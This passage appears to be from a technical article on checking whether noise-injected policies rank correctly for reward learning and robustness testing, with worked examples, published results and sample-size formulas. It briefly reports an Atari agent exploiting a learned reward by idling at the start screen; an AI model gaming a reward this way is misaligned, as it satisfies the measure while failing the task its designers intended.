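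The theorem assumes each rollout's total can be set freely. D-REX's network adds up rewards for individual states, many of which occur in several rollouts, so it won't match the halfway value exactly. The theorem also holds r₁ and r₃ fixed, but in training they can move, since moving all three totals further apart always lowers the loss. Still, the theorem identifies a real limitation of D-REX, whose labels contain only the order of the noise levels and not the size of the differences. SSRR adds the sizes by fitting a sigmoid, but it also assumes that the order is right.

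A policy's score can fall too quickly for widely spaced noise levels to show the decline. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports an Atari agent's scores at ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.03 in six comparisons. In all six, the score fell at each increase in noise, and in one it fell from 406,000 to 171,000 and then to 86,000. Replacing 3% of the actions lowered the score by 52% to 79%. D-REX's Atari noise schedule goes from 0.02 directly to 0.25, so it would not show most of such a decline.

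SSRR used a different kind of noise on a physical robot arm that played table tennis. The arm was controlled by speed commands, which ruled out replacing its actions with uniformly random ones, so the experimenters added between zero and eight Gaussian disturbances to its trajectory. They report a clear decline in performance from the lowest noise level to the highest. This supports the order of those two levels, but not the order of the seven between them.

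### When less noise is not better

A cloned policy can get stuck if it always picks the same action in the same state. In Breakout, for example, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and such a clone may never do so. Brown and colleagues found that most Atari games needed some noise for this reason. Their Atari curves start at ε = 0.01, so the near-monotone decline on those games doesn't show how performance changes when noise rises from zero to 0.01.

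A related problem came up in training, where some of the learned reward functions gave the agent a small reward just for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings per game of a player doing nothing and ranked them below all others. Noise alone did not provide this judgement about the task. The added ranking would also conflict with a series that included ε = 0, because that series would rank a stuck clone best even though it does almost the same as a player who does nothing.

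Policies that are worse than random improve with noise. Chen and colleagues give the example of a simulated cheetah that should run forward. A policy that runs backward earns a much lower return than a random policy, which stays roughly where it is. Replacing the backward policy's actions with random ones slows the cheetah down and raises the return. In this case, a random action has a positive average advantage.

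As the same example shows, every noise series ends at a random policy, so it contains no systematically bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore tried degrading the training instead, for instance by using fewer demonstrations or smaller networks.

Reports of small gains from noise need careful interpretation. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) reports a slight improvement at low noise on PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a block. However, they added the noise to the policy's observations and had trained the policy on observations with the same noise. The result shows that noise can help a policy trained with it, but not that action errors would help a policy trained without them.

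Many recent robot policies generate their actions from random numbers, but scaling this internal noise is not a reliable way to produce a series of steadily worse policies. *LoRN* (2026) scaled the numbers up and down in four such policies and found that every policy failed once the scale was far enough from its normal value in either direction. One policy had no successes when the noise was 0.003 times its typical size. A policy needs these random numbers as input, so reducing them does not make its behaviour cleaner.

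### A test on generated dances

Wang, Zhuang and colleagues applied D-REX's idea outside control in *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2023). Their policy generates a dance from music, one pose at a time. They cloned it from recordings of human dancers, then replaced each pose it generated, with probability ε, by a random one. They evaluated the resulting dances on music from the training set, using several scores that did not depend on a reward model.

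| ε | Distance from human dances (motion) | Distance from human dances (shape) | Diversity (motion) | Diversity (shape) | Match with the beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.94 | 2.71 | 8.01 | 6.20 | 0.2782 |
| 0.25 | 40.45 | 22.39 | 4.41 | 2.40 | 0.2501 |
| 0.50 | 48.59 | 29.80 | 3.72 | 1.61 | 0.2547 |
| 0.75 | 53.79 | 33.35 | 3.31 | 1.32 | 0.2451 |
| 1.00 | 57.18 | 35.67 | 3.04 | 1.17 | 0.2427 |

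Lower is better for the two distances and higher is better for the other three scores. Four of the five scores get worse at every step. The fifth, the match with the beat, is slightly better at ε = 0.50 than at 0.25. The difference is small and may be chance, but it shows that whether a series is in order can depend on which aspect of performance the tester measures.

The decline is also uneven. For motion, 61% of the total increase in distance happens between ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.25. Labels that contain only the order would not show that this step is much larger than the one from 0.75 to 1.

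The dance study also reports the reward model's own scores, which fall steadily from 206 to −92 as noise grows. These scores don't independently confirm the ranking, because the model was trained on labels that assumed this order. It would probably have produced similar scores even if some of the labels had been wrong.

### The check to run

The check needs a ground-truth reward or another measure of success that doesn't come from the noise labels, such as task completion or people's comparisons of videos.

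1. Keep the policy fixed. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports Half-Cheetah returns of 4,609, 4,212, 2,813 and 1,863 as σ rises from 0 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, but it retrained the agent at each level. Its figures therefore combine the effects of noise on learning and on acting. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by adding the noise to the actions of saved policies.

2. Decide what zero noise means. Many policies output a distribution and draw their actions from it, so they are noisy even at ε = 0. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) found that switching this internal noise off rarely hurt. It often made little difference on simple tasks, but a large one for some humanoid robots, whose episodes end when they fall. The setting should be the same at every level of the series.

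3. Include ε = 0, a few levels between 0.01 and 0.1, and wider steps up to 1. The low levels catch both steep early declines and clones that get stuck without noise.

4. Run enough rollouts to see the differences. If returns at each level have a standard deviation of 500, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 500√(2/n) with n rollouts per level. That is 316 for D-REX's five rollouts and 158 for 20. To separate two levels whose true averages differ by 100 by two standard errors takes 200 rollouts each. Starting the rollouts at every level from the same set of initial states can reduce this number.

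5. Compare each level with the next, and record whether the return fell, rose or did not change clearly. Twenty levels give 19 comparisons. If all levels were equally good, a 5% test for a rise would still report about one on average, so a single apparent upturn needs a stricter threshold (0.05/19, or about 0.0026) or a repeat with new rollouts.

6. If the return rises at low noise, look for the cause with single replacements. Run the clean policy, replace one action at a randomly chosen step with a random one, and continue with the clean policy. The average change in return, multiplied by the number of steps, estimates the initial slope of the curve. In the risky-route example, a random first action costs 5 points on average and a random action at each of the four later steps costs 55, so the slope is −225. A positive slope means that random actions are on average better than the policy's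 own, and the rollouts with the largest gains show where.

7. Use only the comparisons that the data support. If neighbouring levels are too close to separate, space them further apart, as D-REX did with its minimum gap of 0.3. If the return clearly rises after some level, end the series there, and report the range of ε over which the decline holds.

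## Checking that the order of different policies survives

To find out whether a ranking of policies survives noise, a tester has to run all of them at the same noise levels and compare the curves. Theory guarantees the order only when noise is so weak that few episodes contain a random action. In experiments, large leads have mostly survived mild noise, but small ones often haven't.

### How much noise the order is sure to survive

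Suppose policy A leads policy B by Δ without noise. By the performance difference lemma, replacement noise changes J(π, ε) by ε/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of a random action. An advantage is the difference between two discounted returns. If the highest and lowest possible rewards per step differ by R, two discounted returns differ by at most R/(1 − γ). Therefore

|J(π, ε) − J(π, 0)| ≤ εR/(1 − γ)².

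At worst, A loses this amount and B gains it, so A stays ahead as long as

ε < Δ(1 − γ)²/(2R).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so a lead of 10 is substantial. Yet the formula guarantees the ranking only for ε below 0.0005, or an average of one random action in 2,000 steps.

Without discounting, a random action can change the return by at most R for each step that remains. For episodes of H steps, the condition becomes ε < Δ/(R·H(H + 1)). On Walker2D, with 1,000 steps and rewards that span about 5 points (R), a policy that leads by 1,000 points (Δ) stays ahead if ε is below 0.0002. At that level, 82% of full-length episodes contain no random action.

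The RECON paper by Chen and colleagues bounds how far a policy's value in a learned simulation can be from its real value if the simulation is slightly wrong at each step. This bound has the same factor of (1 − γ)². Action noise is a similar disturbance because it changes the probabilities of the next state by at most ε. The factor is squared because an error can happen at any of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter, and can then affect the rewards of about as many steps after it.

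The guarantee is pessimistic for most tasks, but in some the ranking changes at a noise level close to the guaranteed limit. Suppose A earns 1 point per step until its first random action and nothing after that, while B always earns 0.9 per step. With γ = 0.99, they score 100 and 90 without noise. B overtakes A at ε ≈ 0.0011, about twice the guaranteed limit. So no formula that uses only Δ, γ and R can give a much higher limit.

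The reversal can also be large. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, construct a task whose dynamics have two possible versions. They compare the best policy for one version with the policy that has the best worst case over both. In the version where the specialised policy does worst, its return is lower than the other policy's by at least c/(1 − γ), where c is a positive constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the gap is at least a fraction c of the highest possible return. Their theorem covers changes in dynamics generally, not action noise specifically.

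A tester can learn more from measurements than from the guarantee. The tester can estimate two policies' initial slopes with single replacements. Dividing the lead by the difference between those slopes gives a first guess at where the policies' curves will cross.

### A reversal worked out exactly

In the following task, every state has two actions. The first action chooses between two routes:

- The long route pays 10 after four more correct actions.
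- The short route pays 8 after one more correct action.

An error on either route ends the episode with a score of 0. Policy A chooses the long route and policy B the short one. They are otherwise identical, so if noise sends A down the short route, A acts there as B would.

As in the risky-route example, each policy takes its intended action with probability p = 1 − ε/2. The long route is then worth 10p⁴ on average and the short route 8p. A enters the long route with probability p and the short one with probability 1 − p, and for B it is the other way round. The difference between their returns is

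J(A, ε) − J(B, ε) = (2p − 1)(10p⁴ − 8p) = (1 − ε)(10p⁴ − 8p).

| ε | A (long route) | B (short route) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.12 | 7.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 6.62 | 7.14 | −0.51 |
| 0.5 | 3.87 | 5.29 | −1.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.48 | 2.83 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0 |

The order flips where 10p³ = 8, at ε ≈ 0.143. B's lead is largest near ε = 0.47 and then shrinks to zero at ε = 1. Both returns fall at every step in the table, so checking each policy separately would show nothing wrong.

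Replacing one action at a time with a random one would have predicted the flip fairly well. On average, A loses 1 point from a random first action and 5 points from a random action at any one of the four later steps, so its initial slope is −21. B gains 1 point from a random first action, because it sometimes leads to the better route, and loses 4 from a random second action, so its initial slope is −3. A leads by 2 points without noise and the slopes differ by 18, so the predicted crossing is at ε ≈ 2/18 ≈ 0.11. This is somewhat too early because A's curve flattens as noise grows.

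The general guarantee is weaker. Episodes have at most five actions and returns lie between 0 and 10, so the same reasoning guarantees the order only for ε below 0.02.

### The order when almost every action is random

At ε = 1 all policies are the same. Just below that, the order need not have anything to do with how good the policies are without noise. To see why, apply the lemma with the uniformly random policy as the starting point and treat the tested policy's own actions as the disturbance:

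J(π, ε) − J(random) = (1 − ε)/(1 − γ) · E[A^random(s, π(s))].

Here A^random(s, π(s)) is the gain from taking π's action once in state s and acting randomly afterwards. The states are those the noisy copy visits, and as ε approaches 1 they become the states a random policy visits. So when ε is near 1, the order of the policies depends on how much a single action from each one helps when all the actions before and after it are random.

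In the two-route task, a random policy completes the long route one time in 16 and the short route one time in two. If play is random after the first action, choosing the long route is worth 10/16 = 0.625 and choosing the short one is worth 4. B's first action, the short route, is therefore better by 3.375, and B's lead is about 3.375(1 − ε) when ε is close to 1. At ε = 0.9 this approximation gives 0.34, and the exact lead is 0.35.

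High noise therefore favours actions that pay off without skilled follow-up. A policy gets almost no credit for carrying out a long sequence of correct actions, or for skill in situations that a random policy never reaches. For example, if a walking robot under random control falls within its first few steps, the ranking of two walking policies when their actions are nearly random depends on how well they start, even if one of them runs twice as fast once it is moving.

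Testing only the two ends of the range is not enough either, because A could lead at low and high noise but trail in between. In episodes of at most H steps, each curve is a polynomial in ε of degree at most H, so two different curves can cross at most H − 1 times before they meet at ε = 1. For H = 1,000, this limit excludes very little.

### A cliff and a frozen lake

The best-known reversal of this kind comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent has to get from the bottom left corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns to the bottom right corner. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step, but if it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start.

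The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. A detour along the top row takes 17, so without noise the edge path is better by 4 points. Sutton and Barto trained agents that took a random action with probability 0.1. Q-learning, which estimates values as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, learned the edge path. Sarsa, which accounts for the agent's random actions, learned the safer path and received more reward per episode during training.

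The curves cross well below ε = 0.1. One of the four possible actions leads over the cliff at 11 of the 13 steps on the edge path, but only at the first step on the top path. If each policy returns to its route after a random detour, the initial slopes are about −304 for the edge path and −46 for the top path. Dividing the edge path's initial lead of 4 by the difference between these slopes puts the crossing near ε = 0.015. At ε = 0.1, each attempt at the edge path has roughly a 24% chance of ending in a fall.

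Panaganti and Kalathil used a similar game, FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice with holes in it. They planned one policy to be optimal for a version in which the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.4. They also planned robust policies for the worst case among all dynamics within some distance of that version's. They then added random actions and counted successes in 1,000 trials.

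The robust policy did consistently better than the standard one. In a further test of 16 robust policies, each planned for a different distance, the same one won most often at every random-action probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

The comparison with the standard policy is harder to interpret. That policy is optimal in the version it was planned for, so it must have led or tied there, and by testing the order had changed or a tie had broken. But Panaganti and Kalathil changed more than the action noise in the test version. They also lowered the probability of moving in the intended direction to 0.2. If the remaining 0.8 is split evenly between the two sideways directions, as in the standard game, the agent slips to each side twice as often as it moves in the intended direction. This change alone could have reversed the order.

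### Walking robots under Gaussian noise

Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, compared four ways of training the simulated robots Hopper and Walker. All of them varied seven physical properties of the robot during training:

- UDR chose the variations at random.
- ADP, the paper's own method, chose the ones that seemed most informative.
- EPOpt concentrated on the variations with the worst results.
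- RARL added an opponent that pushed the robot.

They then added Gaussian noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.4 to the actions and averaged the scores over 30 episodes. On Walker, ADP did better than the other three. On Hopper, it did better than EPOpt and RARL, but the paper reports only that its results were more consistent than UDR's. The noise range starts at 0.1, so these tests can't show whether the order had already changed at weaker noise.

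A second test in the same paper changed the robots' physical properties instead of their actions. On Hopper, EPOpt came first with 1,038, ahead of ADP with 956, the reverse of their order under action noise. But the standard deviations were above 600, so the 82-point gap may well be due to chance.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* includes noise-free scores. Its method, MTC, is the standard algorithm SAC with an added bonus for regular, predictable movement. The experiments cover eight simulated control tasks with 20 training runs each, and the noise tests use 30 episodes per run. MTC had the highest average score at every noise strength.

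MTC already led without noise, so noise was unlikely to change which method ranked first. When each score is divided by the best method's score on that task, MTC averages 1.00 on clean runs, SAC 0.90, and RPC, another method that favours predictable behaviour, 0.87. MTC's lead over SAC comes mainly from Hopper Stand (933 against 683) and Quadruped Walk (944 against 738). Large leads like these can hide a change in order on another task, so an unchanged order in the averages is weak evidence about the individual tasks.

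*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* reports two tasks separately. On Walker Stand, SAC scores 985 and MTC 983 without noise, while MTC is clearly ahead with noise. The order technically flips, but SAC's 2-point lead is only as large as the margin of error. On Cheetah Run, MTC leads by 874 to 811 without noise, and its lead grows with noise.

### Eight tasks from the RECON tests

The 2026 RECON tests compare RECON, task by task, with CMIL, the earlier method it extends. Both train a policy to imitate demonstrations inside a learned simulation, but RECON also uses a second policy to collect data in situations from which the main policy could still recover. The noisy scores are averages over σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.10.

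| Task | CMIL, clean | RECON, clean | CMIL, noisy | RECON, noisy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (return) | 905.8 | 909.1 | 862.9 | 882.2 | Holds |
| Walker (return) | 421.2 | 593.9 | 401.6 | 572.8 | Holds |
| Faucet Close (%) | 30.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 75.0 | Holds |
| U-Maze (%) | 40.0 | 45.0 | 31.7 | 38.3 | Holds |
| PointMaze (%) | 41.3 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 99.0 | Holds |
| Drawer Open (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 | Tie breaks |
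| Handle Press (%) | 75.0 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 77.5 | Flips |
| Hammer (%) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | Flips |

The order of the policies stays the same on five tasks, including all three where the lead without noise was large (Walker, Faucet Close and PointMaze). It reverses on two tasks, where the leads without noise were 5 and 2.5 percentage points. Each figure is a mean over three training runs, and the published table doesn't report the spread between runs, so either reversal could be due to chance.

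In both flips, at least one policy did better with noise, which doesn't fit the simple picture of two success rates falling at different speeds. On Handle Press, noise lowered CMIL's success rate by 7.5 points and raised RECON's by the same amount. On Hammer, both policies almost always failed without noise and did slightly better with it. When two policies both fail nearly every time without noise, their order is weak evidence of which is better.

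Which policy is more robust also depends on the kind of disturbance. On Hammer, RECON leads CMIL by 26.3% to 8.3% when actions arrive one or two steps late, but CMIL leads by 10.0% to 3.9% in the column that combines impulses, dropped or weakened actions and changed physics. The order also changes on Drawer Open, where RECON is slightly ahead with delays and CMIL with everything else.

### Vision-language-action models

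*Vision-language-action models* are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most learn by imitating demonstrations. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven variants of one such model, π0, on the simulated manipulation benchmark LIBERO. Their training method, RobustVLA, is different from the method of the same name by Zhang and colleagues. The variants are the original π0, the fully trained RobustVLA, three versions of RobustVLA that each lack one part of its training, and two that use alternative methods. They ran all seven first without noise and then under five kinds of action disturbance.

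The last column below gives Spearman's ρ between the clean order of the seven variants and their order under each disturbance. It is calculated from the published success rates, and tied variants share a rank.

| Disturbance | Setting | π0 | RobustVLA | ρ with clean order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0% | 95.5% | – |
| Uniform error | up to ±0.04 | 63.5% | 69.8% | 0.33 |
| Gaussian error | σ = 0.3 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 0.49 |
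| Constant offset | 0.03 | 23.0% | 42.3% | 0.22 |
| Component set to an extreme value | probability 0.05 | 52.7% | 58.7% | 0.33 |
| Spike of size 1 | probability 0.05 | 51.7% | 59.7% | −0.13 |

The σ of 0.3 is hard to reconcile with the paper's own finding that π0 fails completely at a noise level of 0.1. Anyone repeating the test should start with a much smaller value.

π0 and RobustVLA swap places under all five disturbances, and the clean order predicts the noisy ones poorly. The noisy orders, by contrast, resemble each other. The order under uniform errors has a correlation of 0.75 or more with each of the other four.

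The table is weak evidence that action noise scrambles the ranking, because the clean ranking contained little information. All seven clean success rates lie between 94.8% and 96.0%. One of the seven variants, BYOVLA, gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes. It changes only the camera images that π0 receives and should not help with action noise, yet its scores under action noise differ from π0's by up to 1.8 points, which is more than the whole clean range. So the table mostly shows nearly tied policies separating under action noise.

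Comparing training strengths gives better evidence of a real trade-off. RobustVLA trains on deliberately harmful action errors up to a set size, and Guo and colleagues tried three limits.

| Size of errors in training | Clean success | Average under the five disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None (π0) | 96.0% | 44.5% |
| 0.015 | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.03 | 95.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.06 | 93.9% | 53.2% |

Clean success falls with each increase, while success under noise rises by about 9 points and then levels off. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. Four policies are not much evidence by themselves, but a negative correlation makes sense because training a policy to tolerate errors may make it somewhat less precise.

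The crossing, if it is real, happens at very low noise. RobustVLA already leads π0 by 1.3 points when the noise is 0.5% of the maximum, and by 8.7 points when it is 5%, so a test that started at 5% would have missed the crossing.

Some pairs of policies mostly keep their order as noise is added. π0-FAST uses the same vision and language model as π0 but generates its actions piece by piece, as a chatbot generates words. π0 outperforms π0-FAST at nearly all noise levels, and the gap widens as the noise grows.

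On a real robot arm, π0 and RobustVLA both succeeded in every trial without disturbances. When the actions, images, surroundings or instructions were disturbed, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of trials on one task and RobustVLA in 92.5%. Each policy had 40 trials, ten for each kind of disturbance. That is enough to establish a difference this large, but only ten of them disturbed the actions.

The clearest reversal in ranking between such models comes from camera noise. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ran four policies 600 times each at several levels of image corruption. OpenVLA beat OFT 76.2% to 67.3% on clean images but lost 6.8% to 32.0% at the third level. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so even a clear lead can reverse. Image corruption works differently from action noise, however, so we can't infer from this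 result how the two policies would compare under action errors.

### Which order to trust

Once a tester has ruled out chance, a reversal is either an error or a finding, depending on what the test is for.

If the policies will run without noise, the goal is to find their order without noise, and the noisy test is only a substitute for measuring it. Someone who ranks the two-route policies at ε = 0.2 picks B and loses 2 points when the policy runs without noise. The reversal is then an error of the test, and the remedy is to lower or remove the noise.

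If the policies will run on imprecise hardware, their ranking under noise is the one that matters. Someone who relies on the clean scores picks A and loses 0.51 points at ε = 0.2. In this case, the reversal is the most useful result of the test because it could not be predicted from the clean scores.

The two mistakes can differ greatly in size. Among the seven π0 variants, choosing by the clean scores could mean choosing π0, which is 6.3 points below the best variant under uniform errors. Choosing by the noisy scores means choosing RobustVLA, which is 0.5 points below the best variant without noise. The mean maximum rank violation shows the same asymmetry, at about 0.7 points with the clean scores as reference and about 5 with the noisy ones. Spearman's ρ doesn't show it because it is 0.33 in both directions.

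Testers often don't know exactly how noisy deployment will be, but they can average each policy's curve over the plausible range of noise levels. If every level between 0 and some maximum is equally likely, policy A is the better choice in the two-route task when that maximum is below about 0.33. This is more than twice the noise level at which the curves cross, because A's lead at very low noise outweighs its deficit just above the crossing.

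The test also has to use the kind of noise expected in deployment. If the differences on Hammer held up in more runs, they would suggest using RECON for a robot with slow communication and CMIL for one with imprecise motors.

Switching to a different measure of performance can also make the ranking seem to reverse. *ARCUS-H* (2026), a test suite for trained policies, combines five measures (competence, coherence, continuity, integrity and meaning) into one stability score. A policy with a high clean return and a low stability score may still lead in return under noise, because the two scores measure different things. A tester has to use the same measure at every noise level to establish a reversal.

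It is best to report the difference between each pair of policies at every noise level, with its margin of error, rather than a single rank correlation for the whole test. For the two-route task, this would show that A leads up to ε = 0.1, B leads from 0.2 to 0.9, and the order switches somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. A reader who knows the noise in their own system can then pick the right policy.

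## Finding where high noise makes the ranking unreadable

As noise grows, the scores of different policies usually move closer together, until a tester can no longer say which one is ahead. Near-equal scores in a results table can have three causes:

- *The true values converge.* Noise chooses so many of the actions that the policies really do perform alike. In the two-route task, both policies average 2.31 at ε = 1.
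- *The score hits its floor.* The policies still behave differently, but the score can't go any lower. If only a full eight seconds upright counts as success, a walker that falls after one second and a walker that falls after six both score zero.
- *The sample is too small.* The true gap is large enough to matter, but random variation between rollouts hides it.

More rollouts help if the sample is too small, and a finer score can help if scores are bunched at the minimum. If the policies' true values have converged, the only remedy is to lower the noise.

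A confidence interval for the gap between two policies helps show whether their performance has converged or the sample is too small to separate them. Suppose a gap of 50 points is the smallest that matters. If the 95% interval runs from −10 to 15, the policies are equal for practical purposes. If it runs from −300 to 320, the test has too few rollouts to show whether the gap is large enough to matter.

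The confidence interval can mislead when scores are at a floor. If two policies each fail all ten rollouts, the measured variance is zero and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. But either policy could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The tester should therefore look at the individual scores and suspect a floor if most of them equal the lowest possible value.

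### Two floors in recent tests

In a robot experiment from *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a floor appeared between two neighbouring noise levels. A robot arm had to close the lid of a coffee maker while an apple, an orange and a banana lay nearby. At every control step, the experimenters added Gaussian noise to the object positions that the policy received, rather than to its actions. They compared their training method, InneR, with plain behavioural cloning and a "nuclear norm" penalty that makes a policy less sensitive to changes in its input. They ran ten trials of each method at each noise level.

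| Added error (standard deviation) | InneR | Nuclear norm | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 mm | 40% | 30% | 10% |

At 2 mm, InneR and the nuclear-norm policy both failed. Their success rates can't show which came closer to closing the lid, but measuring how far the lid was from latching might.

At 1 and 1.5 mm of noise, InneR leads the nuclear-norm policy by only one trial. The sample is too small to rank the two policies, since confirming a true difference between 50% and 40% would take about 380 trials per method. At 2 mm, the ranking is unreadable because the score is at its floor.

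Policies can also score at the floor without added noise. *MSK-Bench* (2026) tests four reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated human body with 416 muscles. The algorithms train a separate policy for each of 22 tasks.

| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean success (%) | 52.00 | 48.36 | 12.82 | 3.36 |
| Robustness to action noise (0–100) | 46.66 | 53.06 | 15.36 | 3.10 |

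SAC and PPO both score 0% on all six locomotion tasks, so testing them there with noise could hardly show which is more robust. PPO's whole average comes from one task, on which it succeeds 74% of the time. Noise seems to barely lower that average because the average was already close to zero without noise.

The robustness score is the average height of the success curve as σ rises from 0 to 0.20. DynSyn-SAC leads on mean success and DepRL on robustness, but this does not establish that noise reverses their ranking. The mean success rates include noise from the training environment, so they are not the zero-noise end of the robustness curves. An average over all noise levels also can't show where two curves cross, or the noise level above which they are too low to compare.

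### How many rollouts a level needs

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap with a two-sided 5% test. Each policy then needs about

n = 7.84 (var_A + var_B) / gap²

rollouts, where var_A and var_B are the variances of single returns. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula treats average returns as normally distributed, which is reasonable for large n.

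In the two-route task, an episode pays 0, 8 or 10, so the variances can be worked out exactly.

| ε | Leader | Gap | var_A + var_B | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.49 | 18.2 | 590 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.51 | 28.4 | 850 |
| 0.5 | B | 1.42 | 36.6 | 140 |
| 0.9 | B | 0.35 | 30.2 | 1,950 |
| 0.99 | B | 0.034 | 27.8 | 190,000 |

The ranking is hard to determine near the crossing at ε ≈ 0.143, where the gap is zero, and near full noise, but fairly easy in between.

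Near full noise, B's lead is about 3.375(1 − ε), and each policy's variance approaches that of a random policy, about 13.8. Since the formula divides by the square of the lead, the test needs about 19/(1 − ε)² rollouts. Raising ε from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the share of intended actions ten times smaller, so the test needs about a hundred times as many rollouts. The same growth occurs in other tasks if the gap between the policies shrinks in proportion to 1 − ε and the random policy's returns vary.

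A gap of 0.034 points is real, but hardly anyone would choose a policy because of it. The tester should decide beforehand on the smallest gap that matters and use that gap in the formula.

For the same reason, comparing policies takes many more rollouts when their success rates are near zero. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 30% takes about 40 rollouts per policy, while distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, although the better policy succeeds twice as often in both cases.

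### Spacing the levels by performance

Evenly spaced noise levels waste effort if performance falls along a sigmoid, as it did in the SSRR measurements. Take a policy with

J(ε) = 1000 / (1 + exp(15(ε − 0.3))),

and a slightly more robust one whose curve has the same shape but is centred on 0.35 instead of 0.3.

| Evenly spaced ε | J | Gap to second policy | ε by performance | J | Gap to second policy |
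|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 6 | 0.15 | 900 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 679 | 138 | 0.24 | 700 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 48 | 0.30 | 500 | 179 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 300 | 174 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 100 | 87 |

The levels on the right divide the fall from 900 to 100 into equal steps (J is rounded to the target value). The gap is at least 48 points at all five. With the evenly spaced levels, there is almost no gap at two of them, and most of the decline happens in the single step from 0.25 to 0.5. Adding more evenly spaced levels doesn't solve this, because with 20 levels from 0 to 0.95, the first policy scores below 50 at ten of them.

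D-REX's minimum gap of 0.3 between noise levels has a similar weakness. When noise increases by 0.3, this curve can fall by more than 800 points or by less than 3, depending on the starting noise level.

Equal performance steps leave out the lowest noise levels, so the tester should add ε = 0 and one or two levels below 0.1.

### Sharing the random draws

Two policies can share their luck. The tester starts both from the same state and gives them the same noise: if the first policy's action at step 40 is replaced by a certain random action, so is the second's. This is known as using common random numbers. The variance of the difference in returns then becomes

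var_A + var_B − 2 cov(A, B),

which replaces var_A + var_B in the sample-size formula. If the variances are equal and the returns have correlation ρ, each shared run is worth 1/(1 − ρ) independent ones, or ten if ρ = 0.9.

The precision gained by pairing seeds can change a conclusion. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 shared random seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval excluded zero with pairing (−0.052 to −0.027) but included it when the analysis treated the runs as independent (−0.097 to 0.018).

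In the two-route task, sharing noise draws between the policies reduces the required rollouts most at high noise. If the same action is correct at every step after the first, sharing reduces the rollouts needed per policy from 590 to about 340 at ε = 0.1, from 140 to about 50 at ε = 0.5, and from 1,950 to about 180 at ε = 0.9. At ε = 0.9, noise replaces the first action in 90% of episodes. Both policies then take the same route, encounter the same errors and get the same return, so these episodes add no variation to the difference in return.

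That example is unusually favourable because the policies differ in only one decision. Two walkers act differently in almost every state, and the same random torque may trip one and steady the other. If their results are negatively correlated, sharing draws makes the comparison less precise, as Sharma notes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) also gives a counterexample to the claim that shared draws always reduce variance. A tester can measure the correlation in a small pilot run before relying on shared draws.

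Setting the same seed for both policies is often not enough to give their rollouts the same noise. If one policy uses an extra random number, for instance to sample its own action, every later draw shifts by one place. *Luck Is Not Skill* suggests tying each draw to an event instead of its place in the sequence. For action noise, the program can generate each draw from the episode and step numbers.

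### Stopping once the evidence is sufficient

The sample-size formula requires a guess at the gap before the test begins. With an anytime-valid test, the tester can skip the guess, add rollouts one by one and stop at any point without raising the error rate. An ordinary 5% test doesn't allow this, because each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. If the tester stops as soon as such a test finds a difference, the true error rate can rise far above 5%.

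N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed for comparing two robot policies, works like a series of bets. The evidence X that B is better than A starts at 1. Each trial runs both policies once, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and updates the evidence:

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξₙ(r_B − r_A)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and ξₙ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the program sets using only earlier trials. The test ends in favor of B when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. With a constant stake of 0.5, a 1–0 win for B multiplies X by 1.5, and a 0–1 loss halves it. Eight straight 1–0 wins would bring X to about 26 and end the test.

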